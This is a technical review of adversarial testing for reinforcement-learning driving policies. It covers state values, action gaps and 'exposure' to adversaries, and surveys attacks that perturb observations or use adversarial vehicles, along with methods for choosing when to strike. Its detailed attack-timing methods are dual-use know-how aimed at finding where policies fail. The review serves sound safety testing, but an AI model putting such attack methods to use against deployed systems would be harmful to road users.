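# Using a learned state-value function to find where a trained driving policy is most exposed

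## Background: driving policies, state values and adversarial testing

A driving policy is a rule that converts a car's sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can write the rule by hand or train it by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward based on how well they turn out. This training often also produces a state-value function, which estimates how well the policy will do from a given situation onward. Trained policies tend to fail rarely and in unexpected places, so testers use this estimate to decide where to look. Situations with a low value, or whose value drops sharply when another car behaves badly, are natural starting points in a search for crashes.

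Searching for the states where a trained driving policy is most exposed is a form of adversarial testing. The *target policy* is the trained policy under test, and it stays fixed during the search. The *adversary* is the agent or procedure, often a second vehicle, that tries to make the target policy fail. Much of the literature uses "victim" for the target policy and "attacker" for the adversary.

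### A car at an intersection

In a simple example, a car has to cross an intersection without traffic lights while another vehicle approaches from the left. The state s consists of the positions, headings and speeds of both vehicles at one instant. At each time step, the policy picks an action a, such as accelerating, holding speed or braking, and the simulator computes the next state s′ and a reward r. The designers set the reward to +10 for reaching the far side, −50 for a collision, −1 for each step of hard braking and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the car reaches the far side or collides.

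The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives two steps later counts for 81% of its face value. A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to every action in every state. Three quantities then measure how good things are:

- The state value V(s) is the expected return when the car starts in s and follows π.
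- The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the car takes action a first and follows π afterwards.
- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the gain or loss from taking a instead of behaving as π usually does in that state.

The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the car ends up. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, write it as

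V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward for that step. Once an episode has ended, the value is zero.

Now let the car pass through three states: s₀ on the approach, s₁ at the edge of the intersection and s₂ in the middle of it. The policy brakes hard at s₀, enters at s₁ without waiting, and from s₂ gets across nine times in ten and collides once in ten. The values come out by working backwards:

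- V(s₂) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4
- V(s₁) = 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6
- V(s₀) = −1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 2.24

If the car had waited one step at s₁, the other vehicle would have passed and the car would have crossed safely, receiving the +10 two steps after the wait. So Q(s₁, wait) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and the advantage of waiting is 8.1 − 3.6 = 4.5. This positive advantage shows a flaw in the policy. The difference between the best and worst action values in a state is one measure of how much the choice of action matters there.

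The values also depend on the other driver. If the other vehicle speeds up, so that three crossings in ten end in a collision, V(s₂) falls to −8 and V(s₀) to −7.48, even though the policy and the starting position are the same. A fall of this kind under an adversary is the target policy's exposure in that state. A value estimate is therefore specific to both the policy and the traffic in which it was measured, and values learned among considerate drivers may not predict what happens among reckless ones.

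### Learning the values

Nobody hands the training program the 10% collision chance. It has to estimate V from experience, and temporal-difference (TD) learning does so after every single step. The method compares the current estimate for s with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, then moves the estimate a fraction α of the way:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

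If the current estimates are 2 for s₁ and 4 for s₂, and the car moves from s₁ to s₂ with zero reward, the comparison figure is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The TD error in the brackets is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, so with α = 0.1 the new estimate for s₁ is 2 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 2.16. This update can be made before the crossing ends. For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, the estimates have been proved to converge to the true values, provided the step sizes are suitable. Real driving has far too many states for a table, so a neural network replaces it, and the proof does not extend to neural networks in general.

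Actor-critic training uses the value estimate to improve the policy. One network, the actor, is the policy, and a second, the critic, estimates V. Suppose the critic has learned the values above, including a value of 9 for standing at the edge of an empty intersection, and on one run the car waits at s₁. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 3.6 = 4.5, which equals the advantage of waiting, so the training step makes waiting more probable.

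The best-known algorithm of this type is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. Each round runs the current policy for a batch of steps, computes an advantage estimate  for every step with the help of the critic, and then makes several passes over the batch to update the networks. Repeated passes can push a policy much too far, so PPO limits the incentive. Let ρ be the new probability of the action divided by its old probability. The actor maximises the average of

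min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) Â)

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits. Once the probability of waiting has risen to 1.2 times its old level, the objective pays nothing for raising it further. On seven simulated robot tasks this version reached an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 for the same objective without any limit. The critic trains alongside, by reducing the squared error between its estimates and targets computed from the rewards the policy collected. None of this makes the resulting driver safe. Clipping restrains the incentive and leaves the size of the actual policy change unbounded, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states outright that it is no safety guarantee.

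*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as one of the most popular algorithms of its class. That popularity is why so many trained policies come with a value network, or critic. Driving needs only the actor, but a tester who has access to the critic can use it as is to identify situations from which training led to poor returns. The critic is least reliable for situations that training seldom visited.

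### Why random testing is slow

The simplest test is to run the policy in many randomly chosen scenarios and count the crashes. If the policy crashes with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing no crashes in N independent episodes is (1 − p)^N, or roughly exp(−pN) when p is small. That chance is about 37% after 1/p episodes and about 5% after 3/p. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the crash rate is below ε therefore needs about 3/ε episodes without a crash, and any reasonable confidence level requires on the order of 1/ε.

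*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) considers a carmaker for whom one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. A car that causes accidents more often than once in 100 million miles is then worse than no car, and the maker would have to test it over at least that distance to be reasonably confident that it does better.

Average return is even harder to estimate than a failure rate when crashes carry heavy penalties. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, guarantees an error below d with probability 1 − δ after w² log(1/δ) / (2d²) episodes, where w is the width of the range of possible returns. If a heavier crash penalty makes that range a hundred times wider, the same guarantee requires ten thousand times as many episodes.

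Simulation makes each episode faster to run but doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed to find a rare failure. Uesato and colleagues trained five driving agents in a racing simulator and tested them on random tracks. For the median agent, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes, or 2.7 hours, to find one crash. Failures were rarer for a simulated humanoid trained to stand upright, with the median agent falling once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would have required more than 300,000 episodes, which is more than training had used. Anyone who stopped much earlier would probably have concluded that the agent does not fall.

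Looking for weak states first is practical because evaluating a neural network takes very little computation compared with simulating an episode. A tester can score thousands of candidate situations and simulate only those with the worst scores. The saving depends on whether the situations with bad scores are the ones where the policy actually fails.

### Two ways to interfere

An adversary can disturb what the target policy observes or change what happens on the road. Schott and colleagues classify attacks this way. An attack on observations alters the policy's input, usually by a small bounded amount, and leaves the true state unchanged. At the intersection, it might shift the measured distance to the other vehicle from 20 metres to 25. This affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's action. An attack on the dynamics changes the next state directly, for instance by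 making the other vehicle go faster, and so affects everything that follows.

The second category also covers interventions that no road user could carry out, such as moving nearby vehicles to new positions between the policy's decision and its execution. In adversarial driving in the narrower sense, the adversary keeps to the rules of the simulator and controls only the other vehicle's throttle, brake and steering. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, argue that this is the realistic threat, because other drivers and pedestrians can affect a car's camera image through their physical actions but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

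Ordinary physical actions can still work through what the target observes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with two simulated humanoid robots, a runner trying to reach a finish line and a blocker trying to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the games. Their adversarial blocker won 86%, even though it never stood up and lay on the ground in contorted positions. When they replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position, the runner won 99% of the games against the same adversary. The adversary had therefore won almost entirely because its body positions disrupted the runner's policy, not because it got in the way.

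Gleave and colleagues deliberately chose robot contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Driving is partly cooperative, and even an optimal driver may be unable to avoid a collision that another car causes on purpose. A crash caused by an adversarial vehicle is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in the target policy than a loss in a robot contest is.

### A fixed target as part of the environment

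Two vehicles that both choose actions form a two-player game, and games are awkward to learn because each player's best behaviour shifts whenever the other's does. Holding the target policy fixed removes the difficulty. Write b for the adversary's action and T(s′|s,a,b) for the probability of reaching s′ when the target takes a and the adversary takes b. Since π no longer changes, the adversary faces the transition probabilities

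T_adv(s′|s,b) = Σₐ π(a|s) T(s′|s,a,b)

and the target's action has dropped out of the list of things to choose. Suppose the target policy enters the intersection nine times in ten and otherwise waits safely, and entering in front of an accelerating car ends in a collision three times in ten. For the adversary, accelerating then has a 27% chance of producing a collision, much as braking on a wet road has some chance of producing a skid. What remains is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and any standard algorithm can tackle it.

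Gleave and colleagues set out this reduction and used PPO to train their adversaries for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the targets. They argue that assuming a fixed target is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. In *VCAT*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2024) apply the same reduction to driving, freezing a trained policy while a second vehicle learns to attack it. An attack's success against the frozen policy may not carry over to a retrained one. When Gleave and colleagues trained a target further against one adversary, it learned to cope with that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat the retrained target.

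### Access to the policy, and the simulators

The tester's level of access to the target policy determines which value estimates are available. With white-box access, the tester knows the network's architecture and parameters, can compute exactly how its output responds to small changes in input, and may be able to read the critic's value estimates directly. With black-box access, the tester can only present situations and record the policy's actions. Gleave and colleagues assumed black-box access, with unlimited samples of the target's actions but no access to its weights. Cai and colleagues also assume black-box access, so they have to guess the target's reward and train their own surrogate value network. A developer testing its own product will usually have white-box access, but an outside assessor may not.

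Most of the driving evidence comes from a few simulators:

- TORCS is an open-source car-racing simulator. Uesato and colleagues used it with a single car and no opponents, so that their search varied the shape of the track and a failure meant hitting a wall.
- highway-env is a lightweight simulator of simplified traffic scenes, in which Cai and colleagues staged three two-car encounters at intersections: a crossing without signals, and a right and a left turn with them.
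- CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving with three-dimensional streets and simulated sensors, and SafeBench is a benchmark built on it that confronts driving policies with dangerous scenarios.

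## From a state value to a measure of fragility

A state can have a low value because the car is already in trouble and no action will change much. It can also have a high value that depends on one correct decision, or on another driver's willingness to give way. "The value is low here" and "the policy is fragile here" are therefore different claims, and V on its own establishes only that the value is low. Three quantities keep the claims apart:

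- The state value V(s) is low when the target policy can expect a poor outcome from s in ordinary traffic.
- The action gap G(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a) is large when the choice of action in s matters a great deal.
- The exposure E(s) = V(s) − min_ν V_ν(s) is large when an adversary can do a lot of damage from s.

In the formula for exposure, ν is an adversary's driving policy, and V_ν(s) is the value of state s for the same target policy when ν controls the other vehicle. The minimum is over admissible adversaries only, meaning those whose behaviour the tester accepts as possible on a road.

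### Four traffic situations

Suppose the car gets a reward of +10 for arriving and −10 for crashing, with no other rewards and no discounting. If the chance of crashing is p, the value is 10 − 20p, so a value of 9 means a 5% chance of crashing and a value of −9 means a 95% chance. In each of four situations, the car has three possible actions. The target policy takes the best one, so V equals the highest action value.

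On an empty road, all three actions are about equally good. At a merge into a closing gap, holding back is worth 8, while the two ways of pushing in are worth −4 and −9. The driver closing the gap is already accelerating hard, so an adversary driving that car could lower the value of holding back only to 7. In a skid toward a barrier, no other vehicle is near and steering barely helps. At a crossing in front of a yielding car, every action works well, but the value falls to −6 if that car stops yielding.

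| Situation | Action values | V | Action gap | V under the worst adversary | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 9, 9, 8.8 | 9 | 0.2 | 9 | 0 |
| Merge into a closing gap | 8, −4, −9 | 8 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Skid toward a barrier | −9, −9.2, −9.5 | −9 | 0.5 | −9 | 0 |
| Crossing in front of a yielding car | 8, 7.5, 7 | 8 | 1 | −6 | 14 |

A tester who flags values below 0, gaps above 5 and exposures above 5 will find a different situation with each measure. Only the skid has a V below 0. Simulations that start there will produce many crashes but reveal little about the policy's decisions in that state, because the best action lowers the crash chance by only 2.5 percentage points compared with the worst. If there was a mistake, it happened before the car reached that state.

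The merge and the crossing both have a value of 8 and look almost as safe as the empty road. At the merge, one wrong choice by the car raises the chance of a crash from 10% to as much as 95%, and only the action gap shows this. At the crossing, the car's own choice hardly matters, but the other driver can raise the chance of a crash from 10% to 80%, which only the exposure shows.

If the target policy instead takes the wrong action at the merge, V is −4, so a search for low values would find this state too. Holding back then has an advantage of 12, which shows that the policy made a bad decision, whereas no action in the skid has a positive advantage.

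### Getting action values from V

The critic that comes with a PPO-trained policy outputs one number per state and no action values. Some other training algorithms learn Q directly, and a tester with access to that network can read the gap from it. Otherwise the tester needs a one-step model, usually the simulator itself:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The tester puts the simulator in state s, tries each action for a single step and applies the critic to the resulting states. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) suggests such one-step rollouts when only a state-value function is available. Trying three actions ten times each takes 30 simulated steps instead of 30 full episodes. Steering and braking are continuous, so the tester must divide them into a finite set of actions or search numerically for the best and worst ones.

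Action values don't measure the exposure, though, because they are valid only for the traffic in which the critic learned. One-step rollouts at the crossing would return 8, 7.5 and 7, but not the −6. Finding the −6 requires a second value, learned or measured while an adversary is acting.

### What counts as a critical state

Researchers call a state critical when the choice of action there strongly affects the outcome, but they disagree about which actions to count and how to weight them. Huang and colleagues subtract the average action value from the best and call the state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. In their highway example, an autonomous car with no vehicles nearby can hold its speed, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence, but it must brake at once if the car in front brakes hard. Their measure gives 8 − (−1.67) = 9.67 for the merge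 in the table and 0.07 for the empty road.

The maximum gap is sensitive to which actions are listed. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) describes a car on a straight, empty road whose driver could suddenly turn the wheel and hit a wall. Listing that swerve as an action with a value of −10 raises the empty road's gap from 0.2 to 19, above the merge's gap. Since a driver could crash on purpose at nearly every moment, a gap computed over every physically possible action would flag nearly every moment.

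The spread of the action values is less sensitive to one absurd option. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, use the variance of Q with all actions weighted equally. If one action in a hundred hits the wall and the rest are worth 9, the standard deviation is 1.9, compared with 7.1 at the merge. In a maze with a single safe passage between two cliffs, their measure was highest in the passage, as it should be. Spielberg and Azaria also propose weighting each action by the probability that the policy takes it, which nearly removes the swerve from the calculation. But if a policy always takes the same action in a given state, this weighted variance is zero everywhere, including at the merge.

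Outcomes can also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the action. In the skid, a car that takes the best action still stops short of the barrier one time in twenty, which gives its returns a standard deviation of 4.4. The choice among the three actions contributes a standard deviation of only 0.2. The law of total variance separates the two sources:

Var(return) = Varₐ[E(return | a)] + Eₐ[Var(return | a)]

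The first term on the right comes from the action and the second from everything after it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, estimate both by nested sampling. They hold the situation fixed, draw several actions, and rerun what follows each one several times. Their agents are language models that use software tools, and they aim to find which response in a long exchange is worth training.

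In one of their tasks, a necessary tool is missing at first and becomes available a turn later. In one sampled group of runs, every response before the tool arrived was the same kind of clean refusal, yet the final reward varied between 0 and 1. The action-dependent variance, estimated by nested sampling, was 0.0267 for the response after the tool arrived and 0.0103 for the one before. Training the later response raised accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, while training the earlier one lowered it by 4.5. This is useful evidence that the action-dependent part of the variance shows where better decisions would improve results, although it comes from a handful of training runs. A driving tester can apply the same sampling scheme in any simulator that can return to a saved state.

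### Forcing random actions

Instead of relying on a learned Q, a tester can override the policy and measure the damage. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of time step t as

c(t,n) = E[return when the policy acts throughout] − E[return when the n actions from t onward are random]

Each available action is equally likely at each of the n steps, after which the policy resumes control. Criticality is measured in units of reward, so a criticality of 5 means an expected loss of 5 points.

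For a single random action, c is V minus the average of the action values. It is 9.67 at the merge, 0.5 at the crossing, 0.23 in the skid and 0.07 on the empty road. Like the action gap, c flags the merge but misses the crossing, because only the target policy's actions are randomized and the other driver keeps yielding.

Forcing the worst action could be a stricter test than forcing a random one, but it requires knowing which action is worst, and this is usually judged from the policy's own value estimates. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a two-page forerunner, explains that random actions were chosen because those estimates may not reflect the policy's failings. If the action the policy ranks last is in fact harmless, the test would understate the criticality.

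Under this definition, true criticality can be low where the policy makes a serious mistake, which is awkward for anyone looking for flaws. Suppose again that the target policy takes the action worth −4 at the merge. A random action there is worth −1.67 on average, so true criticality is c = −4 − (−1.67) = −2.33. It is negative because acting at random would be an improvement. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that true criticality is low when an agent's own actions lead to its destruction.

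Measuring c is also slow. One set of experiments tested agents on two Atari games, Beamrider, in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies, and Pong. Each chosen time step required one run of the game from there with the policy choosing actions, then at least ten more with random actions, until the average loss was accurate to within 0.2 points at 95% confidence. Repeating this for six values of n, from 1 to 32, across both games and two training algorithms took about a week on a single machine.

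For real-time use, they therefore use a proxy that takes little compute. For an agent trained with APE-X, an algorithm that learns action values, the proxy is the action gap. For an agent trained with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, it is the difference between the largest and smallest log-probability. They paired the proxy with true criticality at 1,000 time steps, each from a different episode, to calculate a safety margin, which is the number of consecutive random actions that will, with about 95% confidence, reduce performance by no more than a chosen amount.

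The proxy was noisy. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action did little harm unless the proxy exceeded 5, but 16 in a row did noticeable harm even when the proxy was as low as 1. In Pong, true criticality did not rise steadily with the proxy, and the network appeared to underestimate the importance of a range of situations. States with a large gap are therefore worth a closer look, though a small gap is only weak evidence that mistakes are harmless.

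### How unevenly decisions matter

In both Atari games, most time steps had very low proxy values. The few high values coincided with trouble more often than expected by chance. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, the proxy value just before the agent lost its ship was in the top 5% of all values in 47% of cases. For the APE-X agent, the figure was 22%. If the proxy were unrelated to losing the ship, both figures would be about 5%.

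A supervisor who watched only the top 5% of moments would have seen nearly half of one agent's losses and about a fifth of the other's. The rest came at moments the proxy ranked lower. Such misses are to be expected, because the score depends on what the policy has learned about the game. If the agent never learned in training that a situation is dangerous, the gap there can be small. Huang and colleagues describe the equivalent case in driving, where a car's policy does not treat a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk as critical.

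The safety margins followed a similar pattern. The A3C agent could take an average of 9.2 random actions in a row without exceeding a tolerated loss of one point, but only 2.5 when it was one step from losing its ship.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct measurement in *CARL*, a training method for language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states from 70 tasks, they sampled several actions from the agent's policy. After each action, the agent finished the task using its most probable choices, so any difference in the final reward came from that one action. They define criticality as the standard deviation of the reward across these runs.

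At more than half of the states, changing the action had almost no effect on the outcome. At around 10%, the outcome depended heavily on which action the agent picked, with a standard deviation above 0.4. On a task scored 0 or 1, the maximum is 0.5, and 0.4 corresponds to a decision that leads to success in 20% or 80% of draws. States with high criticality also tended to be ones where the agent's probability was spread over several actions. Shen and colleagues use that spread as a substitute for the full measurement because it takes less computation. By training only on actions from such states, they improved accuracy while updating the policy on 72% fewer actions than a standard method.

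These proportions should not be applied to driving. A search agent makes a few large decisions per task, whereas a driving policy may choose an action several times a second and can often correct a poor one at the next step. The share of single steps that matter is probably smaller in driving, and sequences of steps matter more. Also, not every 10% figure in this literature is a measurement. Karino and colleagues treat 10% of states as critical because they set that share as the cut-off for their method.

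### A second value, learned under attack

None of these criticality measures would have flagged the crossing, because none involves an adversary. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines the worst case for attacks on observations. An adversary is admissible if it never shifts the observed state by more than a fixed distance ε. The strongest adversary is the admissible one that minimizes the policy's value in every state.

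They also show why an adversary that spoils only the current decision is not the strongest. In their example, such an adversary only keeps the agent from taking its best next step, while a stronger one does less damage at first in order to lead the agent into a trap. A large action gap therefore shows how much harm one bad step can do, but the agent's exposure to a series of attacks may be far greater.

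For a fixed policy, the value under the strongest adversary satisfies a Bellman equation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) derives an algorithm that computes this value for every state. This is much harder for large problems, where the obvious approach is to train an adversary by reinforcement learning and measure how far the return falls. That takes many extra simulations, and if the adversary learns badly, the policy looks safer than it is.

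WocaR-RL, a method for training robust policies published in 2022, estimates the worst-case value without training an adversary. Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, replace the ordinary Bellman update with a pessimistic one:

Q_w(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[min Q_w(s′,a′)]

The expectation is over the next state s′. The minimum runs over A_adv(s′), the set of actions the policy would choose for some observation within distance ε of s′. The update therefore assumes that at every future step an attacker will trick the policy into the most harmful action in this set. Liang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges to the true worst-case action value.

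Suppose the car reaches the merge from an earlier state, with zero reward, no discounting and no attacks after the merge. The ordinary update gives the earlier state-action pair a target of 8. If an attacker can add a small error to the measured distance that changes the policy's choice from holding back to the action worth −4, but no permitted error leads to the action worth −9, the pessimistic target is −4. The gap of 17 at the merge overstates what this attacker can do, because the attacker can't make the policy choose the worst action.

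In practice the method has three steps:

1. Calculate upper and lower bounds on the policy network's output over all observations within ε, which gives a set of actions that the attacker might be able to cause.
2. Train a second critic on stored experience, using the reward plus the lowest discounted value in that set as the target.
3. Adjust the policy so that it favours actions with good worst-case values as well as good ordinary ones.

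The bounds are deliberately loose, so the calculated set can include actions that no permitted error would produce. If it included the action worth −9 at the merge, the target would drop from −4 to −9. The worst-case value is then a lower bound, and an exposure based on it is too high. The first step also requires white-box access to the network.

WocaR-RL also uses the action gap, max Q − min Q, to set the weight of a training penalty in each state. The penalty discourages the policy from reacting differently to slightly different observations. In Pong, the weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle. On a simulated running robot, the weighting improved robustness, but the method matched or outperformed competing methods even without it.

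In these results, an agent's ordinary score was a poor guide to its exposure. In the Atari game BankHeist, a conventionally trained agent averaged 1,308 points without interference and 102 under the strongest attack tested, a loss of 1,206. The WocaR-RL agent averaged 1,220 and 754, a loss of 466. There is less evidence for the worst-case critic itself. During training on two simulated robots, its average estimate followed the same trend as the actual return under attack. That comparison doesn't establish whether the critic ranks individual states correctly, which a tester needs it to do to find weak points.

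### Exposure to other drivers

An attack on observations would also leave the crossing unflagged. If the attacker can only trick the policy into one of its three actions there, the worst result is 7, because the other car still yields. For adversarial driving, the minimum has to run over the other vehicle's actions b:

V_adv(s) = min_b Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a,b) [R(s,a,s′) + γV_adv(s′)]

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed target policy, except that the traffic now chooses the actions that hurt the target most. Stored experience from normal traffic contains few or no examples of the other car failing to yield, so learning this value requires simulations in which that car misbehaves. It takes less computation to let the car misbehave for one step and then apply the ordinary critic to the next state. If the critic is accurate, this gives a lower bound on exposure, because it assumes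 that the other driver behaves normally after that step.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) introduces a training framework called ADV-0. Its adversary generates paths for another vehicle in order to minimise the driving policy's return, and a penalty keeps those paths close to recorded traffic. A driver trained with PPO had an average return of 51.65 when the simulator replayed the recorded traffic and 39.13 when the adversary intervened, so its average exposure to this adversary was 12.52. The crash rate rose from 16.8% to 40.7%. Some of the lost return came from failures other than crashes, such as stalling at an intersection, so situations may rank differently when exposure is measured in return than when it is measured in crashes.

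The same driver's measured exposure differs greatly against other adversaries. A rule-based attacker reduced the return by 26.75, to 24.90, and caused crashes in 69.6% of scenarios. With another generator, GOOSE, the return was 51.80 and the crash rate 13.9%, both slightly better than with replayed traffic. A tester who had tried only GOOSE might have concluded that the driver had no exposure. Any single adversary gives a lower bound on the worst case, and that bound is relevant only if the adversary's manoeuvres are admissible. If the rule-based attacker's driving is accepted as realistic, this driver's exposure is more than twice the figure that ADV-0 found.

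These figures are all averages over many scenarios. Ranking individual states by exposure requires both returns for each state, which means using either two critics or two sets of simulations from the same starting point.

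## Choosing the moment to interfere

An adversary that can disturb only a few steps of an episode has to choose which ones. Fewer disturbances make an attack harder to detect, and the steps where a small disturbance is enough to cause a failure show a tester where the policy is weak. The earliest methods were developed on video games and chose steps using the outputs of the target policy's own network. More recent methods, including those for driving, train a second network to choose. Nearly all these methods change what the target policy observes rather than the road itself.

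### Waiting for a high value

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, attacked a policy that had learned to play the Atari game Pong. They used the gradient of the policy network to compute small pixel changes that would move its output away from the preferred action. Disturbing every tenth frame, or about 125 frames per episode, did little harm. They then disturbed only the frames in which the policy's own value estimate exceeded 1.4, about 120 per episode, and the attack was far more effective.

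They chose high values because they wanted to disrupt the agent when it was close to a reward. In Pong, rewards come only when a player wins a point, and discounting makes the value rise as a point the agent will win gets closer. With γ = 0.99, a point the agent is certain to win is worth 0.37 when it is a hundred steps away and 0.90 when it is ten steps away. Peaks in V therefore tend to mark the last moments when the agent can still lose a point it was about to win. The evidence for this choice is a single comparison in one game at one threshold.

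Driving policies usually collect reward continuously, for progress or speed, so a high value may just mean the road is empty. In the four traffic situations in the previous section, a threshold of 8.5 would select only the empty road. Lowering it to 7.5 would add the merge and the crossing, but the adversary would still waste disturbances on empty road. If the adversary waited for low values instead, it would select only the skid.

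A high value does mean that the policy has a lot to lose. The worst possible return in that example is −10, so the exposure in any state is at most V + 10, which is 1 in the skid and 19 on the empty road. The skid therefore isn't worth attacking, but an adversary might still be unable to do any harm on the empty road.

### Waiting for a strong preference

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the choice of moments as an optimisation problem. For an episode of L steps, the adversary should

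minimise R(s̄₁, …, s̄_L), where s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, each bₜ is 0 or 1, and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ

Here R is the target's expected return, δₜ is the disturbance available at step t, bₜ is 1 if the adversary applies it, and Γ is the maximum number of disturbances. A 30-step episode with at most three disturbances allows 4,526 different schedules, and without a cap there are more than a billion. The steps also can't be judged separately, because each disturbance changes the states that follow.

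Since solving this exactly is impractical, Lin and colleagues used a simple rule. They score each state by how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s)

The adversary disturbs the policy whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. If the network outputs action values instead of probabilities, a softmax first converts them to probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/T), with the temperature T set to 1. In the Pong example, a disturbance when the ball is near the paddle makes the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball. The same kind of disturbance does not affect the score when the ball is far away.

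The score based on action values is a compressed version of the action gap. With T = 1, it is 1.00 at the merge, 0.32 at the crossing, 0.16 in the skid and 0.06 on the empty road, so both measures rank the merge first. But the score saturates quickly. A state with action values of 8, 3 and 3 would score 0.98, although its worst action is only 5 below its best, compared with 17 at the merge.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five Atari games, with agents that output action probabilities and agents that learn action values. On average, disturbing the quarter of steps chosen by the rule reduced the reward as much as disturbing every step.

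Like the value threshold, this rule needs a cutoff set by hand, which controls the number of disturbances only indirectly. Both rules also use only the current step, so they can't identify a disturbance that looks harmless but leads to trouble later.

A second attack in the same work does plan ahead. A network predicts future video frames, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a chosen bad state, and the adversary then disturbs each step to make the agent follow that sequence. In three of the five games, the attack reached states up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. It did worse in the other two, which had several randomly moving enemies that made the predictions less accurate. Traffic is likely to cause the same difficulty.

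### Predicting the damage

In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the preference rule on a driving policy in the racing simulator TORCS. The rule needed about 80 disturbances in a 400-step episode to do as much damage as their method did with one. In the episode they plotted, the rule favoured steps 65 to 95, when the car was on a straight, while their method favoured steps 105 to 135, when the car was close to a corner and unstable.

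Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which increases with speed along the track and decreases with distance from the centre line. The policy gets the most reward on the straights, so it strongly prefers one steering action there, even though a mistake is not critical. The score measures the policy's confidence in its choice, which happens to coincide with an imminent loss in Pong but not in TORCS. This is direct evidence that the timing logic of the Atari studies can fail for driving.

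Their own method, the critical-point attack, estimates the consequences of each possible disturbance:

1. Before the attack, train a network on about 20 million frames to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. At each step, predict where the car will be three steps later if nobody interferes.
3. Repeat the prediction for 200 steering angles that a disturbance could induce now, with the policy driving normally afterwards.
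4. If one of these angles changes the car's predicted distance from the centre of the road by more than a threshold, disturb the policy so that it steers that way.

In one example, no angle would have done enough damage at step 36, so the adversary waited. At step 64, one angle would put the car far off course by step 67, so the adversary attacked. The method predicted the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

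Sun and colleagues choose the moment using a hand-picked measure of damage, the car's distance from the centre of the road, rather than a value function. They had tried using the predicted reward, but it became inaccurate when they predicted more steps ahead. Distance from the centre suits a race track, where leaving the road is the main danger, but at an intersection a car can be exactly in the middle of its lane and about to hit another. The method also still needs a threshold.

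The 80-to-1 ratio of disturbances overstates the benefit of good timing. The preference rule always pushes the policy toward its least preferred action, whereas the critical-point attack searches for the most damaging one. Some of the difference therefore comes from the choice of action, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of timing.

### Learning when to interfere

The antagonist attack, from the same work, uses neither the prediction network nor the hand-picked measure of damage. A second policy observes each state and outputs a switch value between 0 and 1 and the action it will try to make the target take. If the switch value is above 0.5 and the adversary has disturbances left, it disturbs the target. Its reward is the target's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns by trial and error when a disturbance lowers the target's reward most, even if the effect comes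 later.

The antagonist needed three disturbances to defeat the agent in both Pong and the brick-breaking game Breakout. The critical-point attack needed two in each game, and the preference rule needed six in Pong and five in Breakout. On four simulated robot tasks, between one and five disturbances were enough. Sun and colleagues did not test the antagonist in TORCS, so the evidence on driving comes from later work.

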